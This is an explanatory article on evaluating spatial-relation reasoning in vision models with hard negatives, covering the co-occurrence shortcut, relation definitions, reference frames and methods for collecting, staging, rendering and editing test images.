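# Testing spatial-relation reasoning with images where the objects are present but the relation is false

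## What a hard negative is and why easy negatives are not enough

A spatial relation is a statement about where one object is relative to another, such as "the cup is on the table", "the dog is to the left of the sofa" or "the worker is near the excavator". Software that processes photographs has to judge such statements to search image collections, guide a robot's arm or monitor a building site for danger. Researchers measure how well it does this with test sets of images, each paired with a statement and the correct answer. How well a test score reflects this ability depends largely on the images for which the correct answer is "no".

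For the statement "the cup is on the table", a photograph of a cup standing on a table is a *positive*, because both objects are present and the stated relation holds. A photograph of the same cup on the floor under the same table is a *hard negative*, because both objects are present but the relation does not hold. A photograph of the table with no cup is an *easy negative*, because at least one of the named objects is missing. A program can reject the easy negative just by noticing that there is no cup, but to reject the hard negative it has to work out where the cup is.

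Suppose a program is asked whether the cup is on the table, and it answers "yes" whenever it finds both objects. It will be right about the photograph of the cup on the table and the one of the bare table. It is using a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Answering that a relation holds because both objects are present is the *co-occurrence shortcut*. Of these three photographs, only the one with the cup on the floor exposes it, because both objects are present and the program wrongly answers "yes".

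An image is a hard negative only in relation to a statement. The image of the cup on the floor becomes a positive if the statement is "the cup is under the table". Benchmark builders can therefore change either the picture or the words to make a hard negative. *ARK* (2026), a benchmark for image search, changes the picture by swapping the positions of neighbouring objects while keeping the kinds and numbers of objects the same. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) changes the words. For an image of a cube to the left of a sphere, its wrong options include "cube right sphere" and "sphere left cube", which name the same two shapes as the correct option.

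### The systems under test

A *contrastive encoder*, such as CLIP or SigLIP 2, turns an image into one vector (a list of numbers) and a caption into another, and scores how well they match by the inner product of the two. Because it doesn't generate text, the tester gives it two captions for one image, or two images for one caption, and checks which pairing scores higher. Search engines use these encoders because an operator can compute the image vectors once, store them, and compare each new query with them. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) report in *Discarded or Unreachable?* that when someone asks such an engine for a dog to the left of a sofa, it returns dogs and sofas in either arrangement. They tested ten encoders on 118,287 photographs, with competing images that showed the same two kinds of object the other way round. On left and right, the encoders scored the correct image above a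 competitor 51 to 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

A *vision-language model* takes an image and text and writes an answer. In the common open designs, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a connecting module converts them into a form the language model can process alongside the question, and the language model generates the answer piece by piece. A tester can therefore ask, "Is the cup on the table? Answer yes or no." But the language model has learned from its training text that cups are usually on tables, so a correct "yes" is weak evidence that the image affected the answer.

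An *object detector with a geometric rule* draws a labelled box around each object it recognises, then applies a hand-written rule to compare the boxes. For example, "left of" holds if the centre of one box is to the left of the centre of the other, and "near" holds if the distance between them is below some threshold. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, describes earlier safety systems for building sites in these terms. Such a program does not use the co-occurrence shortcut, because its rule depends on positions. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that a detector deciding by box centres scored 99.0% on tidy photographs of two household objects but only 77.5% on everyday scenes, and that it gave no answer where it could not find the objects. Geometric rules are also hard to write because one word can describe different arrangements. Goyal, Yang and colleagues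 (2020) point out in *Rel3D* that a painting over a bed does not touch the bed, while a blanket over a bed does.

### Four possible outcomes

When the tester asks a yes-or-no question about each image, every answer falls under one of four headings:

- **True positive:** the relation holds and the system answers "yes".
- **False negative:** the relation holds and the system answers "no".
- **False positive,** or false alarm: the relation does not hold and the system answers "yes".
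- **True negative:** the relation does not hold and the system answers "no".

The vocabulary is a little awkward, because a *positive* is an image and a *true positive* is an answer about one. A "yes" for the cup on the floor is a false positive. A "no" for the cup on the table is a false negative. The usual rates, such as sensitivity and specificity, are fractions calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives. These counts do not separate easy negatives from hard ones, so a tester who pools the two kinds of image cannot tell whether the true negatives came from judging positions or from noticing that an object was missing.

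### A worked example with 100 images

Suppose a tester collects 100 images for the statement "the cup is on the table". Fifty are positives, 40 lack the cup or the table, and 10 are hard negatives, the only images where both objects are present but the cup is not on the table. The program under test recognises cups and tables perfectly and answers "yes" whenever both are present. It scores 90% because it classifies all the positives and easy negatives correctly, but it gets all 10 hard negatives wrong.

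Now the tester throws out the mixture and uses 50 hard negatives instead.

| | 40 easy and 10 hard negatives | 50 hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Positives answered correctly | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Easy negatives answered correctly | 40 of 40 | none in the set |
| Hard negatives answered correctly | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
| Score | 90% | 50% |

The same program's score has dropped to 50%, no better than a coin toss. Its score is always one minus the share of hard negatives in the whole set, so when half the images are positive, the tester can set it anywhere from 50% to 100% by choosing the negatives.

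Scores on the mixed set can also rank programs in the wrong order. A second program might judge where the cup is and get 80% of each kind of image right. On the mixed set, it would score 80%, lower than the program that ignores position. On the set with 50 hard negatives, it would still score 80%, while the other program would score 50%.

Zhou made three versions of each of 355 building-site scenes: one with a worker close to an excavator (the positive), one with the same worker well away from it (the hard negative), and one with no worker (the easy negative). The model had to reply HAZARD if a worker was inside the machine's operating zone, or close enough to it to be in danger of being struck, and SAFE otherwise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, replied HAZARD for 84.8% of the scenes with a nearby worker, 76.1% of those with a distant worker and 11.0% of those with none. Its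 accuracy would be about 87% on a test made of the positives and easy negatives, but only about 54% if the hard negatives replaced the easy ones.

Caution probably explains little of the result, although the question arguably mixes distance with risk and a cautious observer might raise the alarm for a worker some way off. In the quarter of scenes where workers were farthest away, at a distance of at least three and a half times the excavator's apparent size, the model still answered HAZARD 66.3% of the time.

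Easy negatives are still useful. InternVL3.5-8B, the other model in Zhou's study, answered HAZARD for every one of these images, with or without a worker. Positives and hard negatives alone can't distinguish a model that always answers "yes" from one that answers "yes" whenever both objects are present. The scenes without a worker can, because only the first model would answer "yes" to them. A sensible test includes some easy negatives as a control and reports their results separately.

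Standard image-search tests hid the same weakness for a different reason. A model has to match images with captions from a collection of a thousand photographs or more, and most of the wrong captions mention entirely different things, so they work much like easy negatives. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of the captions in two such collections. In separate runs, they cut the images into strips or squares and shuffled those. Most of the models lost only a little accuracy, although the shuffling had destroyed most of the information about what was where. The researchers also had models choose between captions such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". On spatial relations, CLIP averaged 56% and BLIP, another model of the period, averaged 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

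### How this differs from testing for object hallucination

Object hallucination means reporting an object that is not in the image. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a widely used test for it built from questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" According to *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), the most common version of POPE uses 500 photographs, with three questions about objects that are present in each and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects may be random ones or the most frequent ones in the collection. In the "adversarial" variant, they are the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph. For example, the test might ask about a chair when the photograph shows a dining table without one.

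Co-occurrence can mislead a model in both tests, but it causes different mistakes. In POPE, the model reports a chair that isn't there because tables usually come with chairs. In a test with hard negatives, both objects are present, and the model asserts a false relation between them. A model could therefore get a perfect score on POPE and still answer "yes" whenever it is asked whether a cup is under a table. Li and colleagues acknowledged this limit and left errors about object positions to later work.

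The two literatures also use the term differently, which can mislead anyone comparing benchmarks. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, apply "hard negative" to an image that lacks the target object but contains its usual companions, such as a kitchen without a frying pan. For the statement "the pan is on the stove", that kitchen is an easy negative because the pan is missing. "Easy" describes what the image contains, not how often models get it wrong. The 29 models they tested scored an average of 51.9% on questions of this type, which asked whether an object was present across several images at once, though GPT-5 reached 88.6%.

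### Where the idea came from

Visual Relationship Detection and Visual Genome, which researchers used to train and test relation recognisers in the 2010s, contained only true statements, so testers had no false statements with which to catch false positives. Both collections were also lopsided. In Visual Genome, 89% of the spatial relations involving a table put something "on" it, so a program could guess the answer without the image.

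For *SpatialSense*, Yang, Russakovsky and Deng (2019) included equal numbers of true and false relations for every spatial word, and asked people to find examples that would fool a simple program. Goyal and colleagues (2020) made pairs of nearly identical computer-generated scenes, with the same objects and background, in which the relation is true in one scene and false in the other. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) paired captions as well as images, using two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. It also introduced a group score, which a model earns only by getting every match right. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) has more than 10,000 true-or-false captions for everyday photographs, covering 66 relations. People got about 95% of them right, and the models of the time around 70%. *What's "up" with vision-language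 models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) used more tightly controlled photographs of the same two objects in four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table.

The box-centre detector scored 99.0% on the photographs by Kamath and colleagues and 77.5% on the everyday scenes of Liu and colleagues. Later benchmarks have continued to use contrasting pairs. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) uses contrasting pairs of new real-world images and captions. It reports that most of the open and commercial models tested did poorly, but that prompting them to reason step by step improved their results significantly.

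## Defining the relation so that "false" has a definite meaning

Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a tray and the tray on a table. Some people would say the cup is on the table, and others would say it is only on the tray. If the tester uses the photograph as a hard negative for "the cup is on the table", every "yes" will count as a false alarm, even though many people would give the same answer. Before collecting images, the tester therefore needs to write down a rule for deciding when the relation is false, and different kinds of relation need different rules.

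### What decides whether a relation holds

For horizontal relations, such as left of and right of, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou label their images by comparing box centres, but keep only pairs that are clearly separated horizontally. Without that condition, the rule gives wrong labels for wide objects. A cat sitting in front of the left half of a sofa has its centre to the left of the sofa's centre, but few people would say the cat is to the left of the sofa.

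Vertical relations, such as above and below, allow the same comparison using height, but an object's height in a photograph partly reflects its distance from the camera. In a picture of a flat car park, the more distant of two cars usually appears higher up, although neither is above the other.

Depth relations, such as in front of and behind, usually depend on which object is nearer to the camera. A photograph doesn't record this directly, so people infer it from which object hides part of the other, how large each one looks and where each meets the ground. When two objects are at nearly the same depth with a gap between them, people have little evidence of which is nearer.

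Containment relations, such as "in" and "inside", depend on whether one object encloses the other. Bounding boxes are a poor guide to this. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a dog on a pier is not in the water, but a program has to take account of the pier to work that out. It can also be unclear whether partial enclosure counts. Most people would say that flowers are in a vase even if most of each flower is outside it.

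Contact relations, such as "on" and "touching", require two surfaces to meet, and "on" usually implies that one object holds the other up. An overhead photograph may not show whether a hand is resting on a bed or hovering over it. If a cup is on a tray and the tray is on a table, it is also unclear whether the cup counts as being on the table.

Proximity relations, such as near and far from, have no natural boundary. Liu and colleagues point out in *Visual Spatial Reasoning* that being near an oven is very different from being near a train. Other objects can matter too. Yang and colleagues note that two students who look close together may not be next to each other if a third student is standing between them.

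### Reference frames

Suppose a photograph shows a chair facing the camera, with a lamp beside it, towards the left edge of the picture. From the camera's viewpoint, "the lamp is to the left of the chair" is true. For someone sitting in the chair, the lamp is on the right, so the statement is false. If the chair faced away from the camera, the statement would be true from both viewpoints.

The *reference frame* is the viewpoint from which people interpret such words. Linguists call the viewer's viewpoint a relative frame and the chair's own an intrinsic frame. Depth words have the same ambiguity, since "behind the chair" can mean farther from the viewer than the chair or on the side with the backrest.

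In *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Liu and colleagues told annotators to mark a caption true if it held in either frame, and false only if it failed in both. A model should therefore reject the negatives whichever frame it uses. But some images then have no left-right negative. For the lamp and the chair facing the camera, "left of" is true in one frame and "right of" is true in the other, so both captions count as true.

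The rule also penalises a model that always uses the camera's viewpoint. Of 616 true captions about left and right, 518 used the relative frame, 68 used the intrinsic frame and 30 were true in both. A model that judged every caption perfectly from the camera's viewpoint would wrongly reject the 68 intrinsic-frame captions and accept only 89% of the 616.

How often people use each frame depends on the picture and on who is labelling it. The intrinsic frame accounted for 16% of the captions that mentioned a person and 9% of the others. Most of the annotators were native English speakers, and all had university degrees. Liu and colleagues cite a study of schoolchildren on Croker Island, Australia, in which speakers of Standard Australian English preferred the relative frame for "in front of" and "behind", while speakers of Aboriginal English preferred the intrinsic frame.

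RocketScience, the benchmark in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, uses the camera's viewpoint throughout. Its images contain no people, which avoids phrases such as "on the person's left". This simplifies scoring, but chairs and cars also have fronts, so stating the viewpoint in the question is still safer. Showing the model two images does not remove the ambiguity. Many of the benchmark's left-right pairs are a photograph and its mirror image. In a mirrored copy of the lamp photograph, the chair would still face the camera, but the lamp would be on its other side. The caption "the lamp is to the left of the chair" would then fit the original from the camera's viewpoint and the mirrored copy from the chair's viewpoint.

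### Contradictions and alternatives

Once the tester has fixed the frame of reference, the lamp cannot be both to the left and to the right of the chair. But a lamp that is not to the left of the chair need not be to the right of it. It could be directly behind the chair or hanging above it, in which case "left of" and "right of" are both false.

In other pairs of relations, both can be true at once. A lamp can be to the left of a chair and also behind it, and a cup on a table is normally above the table as well. When a tester makes negatives by changing a word in a true caption, changing "the cup is on the table" to "the cup is under the table" gives a false caption, but changing "on" to "above" usually gives another true one, and a model that answers "yes" to it is correct. RocketScience includes some pairs that are not direct opposites, such as a shoe in front of a box and a shoe to the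 right of a box, and acknowledges that these leave more room for interpretation.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, set out such connections explicitly. Their method checks a model's yes-or-no answer about a relation by asking the same model about other relations that would contradict or support it. For this they drew up a graph, a set of relations with links between them:

| Claim | Contradicted by | Weakly supported by |
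|---|---|---|
| left of | right of | – |
| above | below | – |
| in front of | behind | – |
| inside | contains | – |
| on | below | above |

Each link applies to the two objects in a fixed order. The graph handles the reverse wording by swapping the objects and inverting the relation, so "the table is to the right of the cup" becomes "the cup is to the left of the table". Two relations count as contradictory only if they are visually incompatible in the benchmark's reference frame. The graph leaves out "near" and "far" because whether one excludes the other depends on scale and context. It includes the link between "in front of" and "behind", but its reliability has to be measured because viewpoint and overlap can make depth hard to judge.

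The method also requires more evidence for "yes" than for "no". To support the answer that a cup is on a table, the evidence for "on" has to outweigh the evidence for "below". If the model answers that the cup is not above the table, this counts against the "yes" at half weight. Weak evidence for "on" is enough to support a "no". The method does not require evidence that the cup is below the table, because the cup might be beside it.

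These cautious links still have exceptions. A lamp on a ceiling is both on the ceiling and below it. Liu, Qiu and colleagues also apply the left-right link to *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, where the either-frame rule can make both the "left" and "right" captions true. A contradiction does not always make a useful negative. "The beetroot contains the bin" contradicts "the beetroot is inside the bin", but anyone could reject it without seeing the picture. RocketScience changes the image instead, showing the beetroot inside the bin in one photograph and outside it in the other.

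The graph covers 1,249 of the 2,195 statements in one of the *Visual Spatial Reasoning* test sets. The remaining 946, or 43%, include 225 about proximity. For those, a tester needs some way other than an opposite word to decide what is false.

### A numerical rule for near and far

To decide where to place the worker in each edited building-site scene, Zhou used a measured distance:

d = (distance between the centres of the worker's box and the excavator's box) ÷ √(area of the excavator's box)

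Dividing by the square root of the area expresses the distance in units of the excavator's apparent size, so d stays the same if someone enlarges the picture. Under the main rule, a worker is near if d is between 0.35 and 1.10 and far if d is at least 1.40. The two positions in a pair must also differ by at least 0.55.

Suppose the excavator's box is 400 pixels wide and 225 pixels high. The square root of its area, 90,000 square pixels, is 300 pixels. If the worker's centre is 240 pixels to the right of the excavator's centre and 70 pixels below it, the distance between them is √(240² + 70²) = 250 pixels. That gives d = 250 ÷ 300 = 0.83, so the worker is near. If the worker is instead 600 pixels to the right at the same height, the distance is about 604 pixels and d is 2.01, which is far. At 360 pixels to the right, d is 1.22, which falls between the two ranges, so the worker gets neither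 label.

Zhou used looser limits when no position satisfied the main rule and when repasting workers who had come out too small to recognise. Some of the "far" workers may therefore be closer than 1.40, although three-quarters of them were at about 1.59 or more. The median was 0.79 for the near workers and 2.23 for the far ones.

The main weakness of d is that it measures distance only across the image, so a worker standing 20 metres behind the excavator can appear right beside it and have a d of 0.8. Zhou reduced this problem by keeping the two positions at a similar height in the picture, within 12% of the image height under the main rule, so that the worker seemed to be at a similar depth in both.

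The value of d also depends on the excavator's orientation. Seen from the front, the same machine might have a box of only 40,000 square pixels, so a distance of 250 pixels would give a d of 1.25 instead of 0.83. The box also doesn't show how far the arm can reach. Some evidence suggests that the near range is sensible. In 50 unedited photographs that people had labelled as showing a worker inside the operating radius, d ranged from 0.07 to 0.99. But this doesn't show that every worker with a small d is in danger, and there is no reason to expect the same thresholds to work for other pairs of objects, such as a cup and a plate.

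### Several instances and tiny objects

A precise rule for "left of the chair" works only if readers can tell which chair the statement means. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou had this problem when they built their image-search test from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with outlines around the objects. They first accepted any object that covered at least 1% of the image, but then found that "a person to the left of a bus" could refer to a person only 32 pixels in size. They had also counted only the objects above the size limit, so a room with several chairs could be treated as having one. Correcting these problems cut the set of horizontal items by 45%, from 12,248 to 6,761.

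Liu and colleagues, who also used COCO, excluded images with more than one instance of either object. They set a much higher minimum object size of 30,000 pixels, about a tenth of a 640-by-480 photograph. This makes the pictures clear, but the scores are little evidence of how a model handles small or distant objects.

A test can keep crowded scenes if it identifies the objects more precisely. Yang and colleagues supply a box around each object along with its name. RocketScience sometimes uses descriptions, for example to distinguish a crushed milk carton from an intact one. With descriptions, however, a model that can judge left and right may still fail because it cannot tell which carton is crushed.

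### Annotator agreement and borderline items

People can apply the same written rule differently, and their disagreements show where it is unclear. For *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, at least three people checked each of 12,809 captions without seeing the original label. All of them agreed with the label for 69.1% of the captions. Liu and colleagues kept the 10,972 captions for which at least two-thirds of the checkers agreed with it. They also examined 100 disputed examples and found that about 30 were annotation errors and the rest were ambiguous. People disagreed often about "in front of", which depends on the frame of reference, and about "near" and "close to", which are vague. They disagreed least about part-whole relations and words such as "inside" and "outside".

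Human accuracy on this benchmark is about 95%, based on two more people who labelled 500 items from the finished test set. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.895. If true and false labels are equally common, this means people agreed about 95% of the time. Both figures are for a test set from which the researchers had already removed the most disputed captions, so they overstate how clear such relations are in ordinary photographs.

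Overall accuracy can also hide lower accuracy on individual relations. In the human evaluation by Yang and colleagues, the majority vote of several people matched the label for 94.6% of items overall, but for 90.0% of "above" items and 88.8% of "to the left of" items. When a model gets an item wrong and the majority also disagreed with its label, the label may be at fault, so it is worth publishing human accuracy for each relation alongside the model's.

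Discarding borderline items is the simplest way to handle them, and it makes sense when no answer is defensible. But it can also remove the cases that matter most in use. For example, Zhou's main rule gives no label to a worker at a d of 1.22, yet a site alarm would have to either sound or not.

Another option is to keep these items and report them separately. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou did this with 28,147 horizontal items that failed their size or single-instance checks. Their method for recovering object positions averaged 87.4% on the clean items and 83.2% on the ambiguous ones, a difference that a pooled score would have hidden. Some of the drop occurs because the method assigns each named object a single location, so it cannot handle several instances of the same object, such as chairs. Liu and colleagues also released their unfiltered captions, with information about the annotators, so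 that others can study the disagreements.

For vague relations, the tester can ask for a comparison instead. RocketScience shows two images with a caption such as "scissors close to the door", and the correct image is the one with the scissors closer to the door. This needs no threshold, so the worker at 1.22 can be used when paired with one at 2.01. However, a model that picks the closer worker can still be wrong about whether either is close enough to be in danger, so a system that must raise an alarm from a single image still needs a yes-or-no test.

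## Obtaining images with both objects present and the relation false

After writing a rule for when "the cup is on the table" is true, the tester needs pictures that contain a cup and a table but have the cup somewhere else. Ordinary photo collections have few of these, because people usually put cups on tables and seldom photograph cups on the floor. The tester can search for these rare pictures, create them, or pair a photograph of a cup on a table with a false caption.

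These methods differ mainly in how much else changes along with the relation. If every positive shows a kitchen and every hard negative shows a garage, a model can separate them by the room. The ideal is a *minimal pair*, two test items that differ only in the spatial relation. But tight control usually takes more labour or makes the images less like those the model will encounter in use.

### Searching annotated photographs

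The easiest source is a collection in which people have already marked the objects. A program can then find every photograph with one dog and one sofa and compare their positions. Kamath and colleagues built COCO-spatial this way from COCO's validation photographs. They kept images with a single instance of each object named in the caption, each covering at least 3% of the picture. Every image has a true caption and a false one that differs by a single spatial word. Because one object is often both above and to the left of another in everyday scenes, they used only opposites that exclude each other, such as left and right. The resulting set has 2,687 images.

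The researchers built GQA-spatial from GQA, an existing set of questions about photographs. Over 92% of GQA's validation questions mix several kinds of reasoning. For example, a question about men to the left of the person holding an umbrella also requires the model to find that person. The researchers kept only simple questions whose objects were all in the picture, removed confusing images by hand and turned the questions into captions, which left 1,451 images. Both sets include some items about a single object, such as whether a dog is on the left of the image. A test of relations between two objects should exclude these items.

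A test of image search needs wrong images rather than wrong captions. For a query such as "a dog to the left of a sofa", Mostajabdaveh and Zhou searched COCO for competitors, which in this case are photographs with the dog on the right. A full set had 20 competitors. Of the 6,595 left-right queries with at least one competitor, 4,812 (73%) had a full set. For above and below, only 1,110 of 3,114 (36%) did. Many vertical arrangements are probably rarely reversed. For example, photographs of a kite above a person are easier to find than photographs of a person above a kite.

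Searching for existing photographs provides real clutter and lighting, which helps a tester estimate how often a model will be wrong in use. But usually little stays constant between the photographs except the kinds of object. The dog on the left in one photograph and the dog on the right in another are different dogs in different rooms, so a wrong answer could have many causes. Photographers also tend to arrange scenes in regular ways. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that encoders differed detectably from chance in 12 of their 20 comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points, about as much as the leftover regularities in layout would produce.

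### Asking people to fool a simple program

People asked to write a false statement about a photograph may write one that is obviously false without the picture, such as "the table is on the cup". Yang and colleagues collected SpatialSense through a game designed to discourage this. An annotator picked one of eight photographs, and the software requested either a true or a false relation. The annotator clicked on two objects, typed their names and chose one of nine spatial words. A program that the researchers called a robot then guessed whether the relation was true.

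The robot predicted whether the relation was true without using the photograph. It averaged two predictions, one based on the objects' names and the other on the positions of the clicks. If it was correct, it showed the annotator which cue had given the answer away, and the annotator tried again. The task ended only when the robot was wrong. In the paper's illustration, the robot correctly judges "stove on fridge" to be false, so the annotator has to think of a more plausible false relation.

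Yang and colleagues first trained the robot on 7,850 relations gathered without the game. They retrained it periodically so that annotators could not keep exploiting the same weakness. Other workers checked the relations and drew boxes around the objects. The finished set has 17,498 relations on 11,569 photographs. Of these photographs, 10,180 come from Flickr and 1,389 from NYU Depth, which also includes depth data.

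To see what the game had achieved, the researchers made a comparison set called SpatialNaive. People proposed its 3,925 true relations freely, while a program generated its 3,925 false ones at random for people to check. They then trained simple models to judge relations without the picture:

| Information available to the model | Accuracy on SpatialNaive | Accuracy on SpatialSense |
|---|---|---|
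| Names of the objects and the spatial word | 69.2% | 56.4% |
| Positions of the objects and the spatial word | 71.3% | 65.2% |

The game removed much of the help from object names but less of the help from positions. Some of the help from positions should remain, since an object's position is real evidence about whether it is to the left of another object.

The method typically produces some debatable statements, because an annotator succeeds whenever the robot is wrong. Yang and colleagues observed that annotators often judged left and right from an object's own viewpoint, so a person "to the left of a car" might appear on the right of the picture. This makes the objects' positions less revealing, but it also introduces the disagreements about reference frames described earlier. The method also needs a lot of human labour and protects only against the cues that the robot used. Anyone repeating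 the exercise now would want a much stronger text-only opponent than one from 2019.

### Staging photographs

A photographer can move one object and keep the rest of the scene the same. For What'sUp, Kamath and colleagues took 820 photographs in 205 sets of four, using a tripod and keeping the lighting almost unchanged. In 408 of the photographs, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table, chair or armchair. In the other 412, one object is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another on a black tabletop.

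Staging can produce several hard negatives from each photograph. A set of four photographs comes with four statements, each true of one photograph and false of the other three. This gives 12 hard negatives per set, or 2,460 from the 820 photographs. Staging also supplies arrangements that are rare in ordinary collections. For example, the researchers lifted a dog onto a table to balance the many pictures of dogs under tables.

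The two parts of What'sUp are useful to compare because they differ in how much expectation helps a model. It can get some of the first part right just by expecting objects to be in their usual places, such as a mug on a table. Expectation helps little in the second part, where two objects of similar size sit on a tabletop in no usual arrangement.

The typical flaw is a narrow range of scenes. What'sUp has plain backgrounds and clearly separated objects, and people correctly labelled all 100 of the items they checked. A model that does well on it may still do poorly on images of cluttered scenes, such as a crowded kitchen.

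*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* describes an attempt to keep the control but vary the surroundings. The researchers took the RocketScience photographs with a phone in Europe and the United States, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. Within each pair, the light stays the same and both objects appear in both photographs, as in the pair with the beetroot inside the bin in one photograph and outside it in the other.

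RocketScience has 482 image-caption pairs, grouped so that two images and their two matching captions form a contrastive pair. The contrastive pairs cover horizontal position, vertical position, depth, proximity and order roughly evenly. One researcher labelled the images and two others checked them, and they revised the labels until all agreed.

The researchers took new photographs because models may have seen older test images during training. They acknowledge that this advantage fades once a benchmark is public, and suggest judging a benchmark's difficulty by the scores models achieved when it came out.

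### Mirroring or rotating an arrangement

When the objects can't be moved, as with a house and a tree, flipping the photo horizontally reverses their left-right relation, as in RocketScience's mirrored pairs. A flip takes almost no effort and preserves the objects, colours and lighting. However, it changes only left and right, so a cup on a table is still on the table in the mirror image.

The typical flaw of flipped copies is that models can detect the flip. Backwards lettering is the obvious sign, and RocketScience did not mirror photographs in which this would distort relevant text. Models can also respond to subtler differences. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou compared how well encoders matched a caption to a photograph and to its mirror image. One encoder scored the original higher 63.1% of the time with true captions about left and right and 62.1% of the time with false ones, so most of its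 apparent success with true captions came from favouring unflipped pictures. A tester can guard against this by making the flipped copy the correct answer in half of the items.

Rotating the objects produces a more symmetrical set of images. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cut two objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them on a plain background and moved them around a shared centre in quarter turns, keeping both upright. If the first object begins to the right of the second, the next three pictures show it below, to the left and above. They made 300 such sets, or 1,200 images. The objects exchange places between each set's first and third pictures, so the location of the empty space doesn't indicate which relation is true.

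The relations used were above and below rather than on and under, because on and under also involve support. The pictures are easy to make in large numbers but don't look like ordinary photographs. They can show whether an encoder distinguishes arrangements when nothing else varies, but not how it will perform on images of real streets.

### Rendering scenes

A computer-generated scene records exact three-dimensional positions, whereas a tester has to guess at depth in a flat picture. For Rel3D, Goyal and colleagues paid people to arrange two objects in a virtual room until a relation such as "cup on table" held. Workers then received a finished scene and moved one object just far enough to make the relation false. The software let them move or rotate the object only along a randomly chosen axis, though they could ask for another if no movement worked. This produced more varied negatives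 than letting everyone choose the easiest move, since one worker might slide the cup off the edge while another lifted it into the air.

The smallest change that makes a relation false can be hard to see from some angles. Goyal and colleagues therefore rendered both scenes from the same 12 camera positions, or three when the relation depended on the observer's view. Three people judged each image, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose original labels a majority confirmed. The final dataset has 4,995 pairs of scenes and 27,336 images, covering 67 kinds of object and 30 relations.

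About 20% of the negatives look unnatural, such as a scene with a chair hanging in the air. Their labels are still correct, but instead of judging the relation, a model could learn to answer "no" when something is floating. The workers marked these scenes, so a tester can leave them out.

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate both the pictures and the questions in *GridVQA-X*. Each picture is a grid of coloured shapes, with a question such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" They wanted to evaluate software meant to show which parts of an image and question led to a model's answer, so they needed pictures on which a model could not succeed by ignoring positions.

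They require every question about a relation to have some object that matches the description but violates the relation. If the question is how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle, at least one red square must not be to its left. If two red squares are to the left and one is to the right, a model that ignores the relation will answer three instead of two.

A question can also have several conditions, such as "left of the blue circle and above the green triangle". Here the program adds one red square that is to the left of the circle but not above the triangle, and another that is above the triangle but not to the left of the circle. In symbols, if V<sub>i</sub> is the set of grid positions that satisfy condition i, the extra object for condition k goes somewhere in

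C<sub>k</sub> = (⋂<sub>i≠k</sub> V<sub>i</sub>) \ V<sub>k</sub>

These are the positions that satisfy every condition except k. A model that leaves out condition k will count the extra object as well.

The rule works better for counting than for yes-or-no questions. If the question is "Is there any red square left of the blue circle?" and there is one, a model that ignores positions will correctly answer "yes", however many other red squares the picture contains. A yes-or-no test therefore also needs pictures that contain both objects but have no red square left of the blue circle.

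Belsare and colleagues also generated a contrasting set in which the shortcut always works, because no red square appears outside the permitted area. A model trained on this set scored 100% on it but 49% on the set that followed the rule.

Once the software exists, rendered scenes take little effort to produce, and the tester can vary one property at a time. Their usual weakness is that they differ from photographs. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* gives the example of CLEVR, an older dataset of rendered shapes on which models scored nearly perfectly for years while still struggling with similar tests on real images.

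### Editing photographs

Editing keeps a real scene and changes the position of one object. Zhou's worker and excavator study, from November 2026, shows how this works in practice and how many attempts fail. Zhou started with 10,013 photographs of building sites, of which 723 had both a marked worker and a marked excavator. The procedure then had five steps:

1. **Find both objects.** An object detector draws boxes around the people and excavators, and a second program traces the outline of each worker.
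2. **Cut out one worker.** From the workers who are large enough and fully inside the picture, the software selects the one closest to the excavator and saves the cutout with softened edges.
3. **Clean the background.** The software removes every worker and fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels. This leaves smears on soil and machinery, so an image generator repairs the filled areas. The rest of the picture stays unchanged.
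4. **Paste the worker twice.** One copy of the background receives the worker near the excavator, and another receives the same worker far from it, on about the same level of ground.
5. **Screen the pairs.** A person inspects each pair and rejects it if anything besides the worker's position has gone wrong.

The chosen worker is removed from the original position and pasted into both the near and the far picture, even when that worker was already near the excavator. If the near picture were an untouched photograph and the far picture an edited one, a model could tell them apart by the traces of editing.

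A pair had to meet seven criteria:

- Each image shows exactly one worker.
- The worker is fully visible.
- The worker has the same appearance and size in both images.
- The original location shows no remains of the removed worker.
- The near position is plausibly inside the machine's operating zone.
- The far position is plausibly outside it.
- The machinery and the shape of the scene are unaltered.

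Most pairs failed at first:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Scenes with a worker and an excavator | 723 |
| Scenes processed to obtain 500 pairs | 652 |
| Pairs generated | 500 |
| Pairs accepted at the first screening | 80 |
| Pairs sent for repair because the worker was too small | 315 |
| Repaired pairs generated | 303 |
| Repaired pairs accepted | 271 |
| Pairs in the final set, as reported | 355 |

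The software failed on 152 scenes, 115 of them because the picture had no position far enough from the excavator. Only 16% of the generated pairs passed the first screening. Of the 420 rejected, 315 had a worker too small to identify, 56 had leftover workers and 36 had a worker partly cut off. The other 13 had visible editing marks, inconsistent workers or implausible positions.

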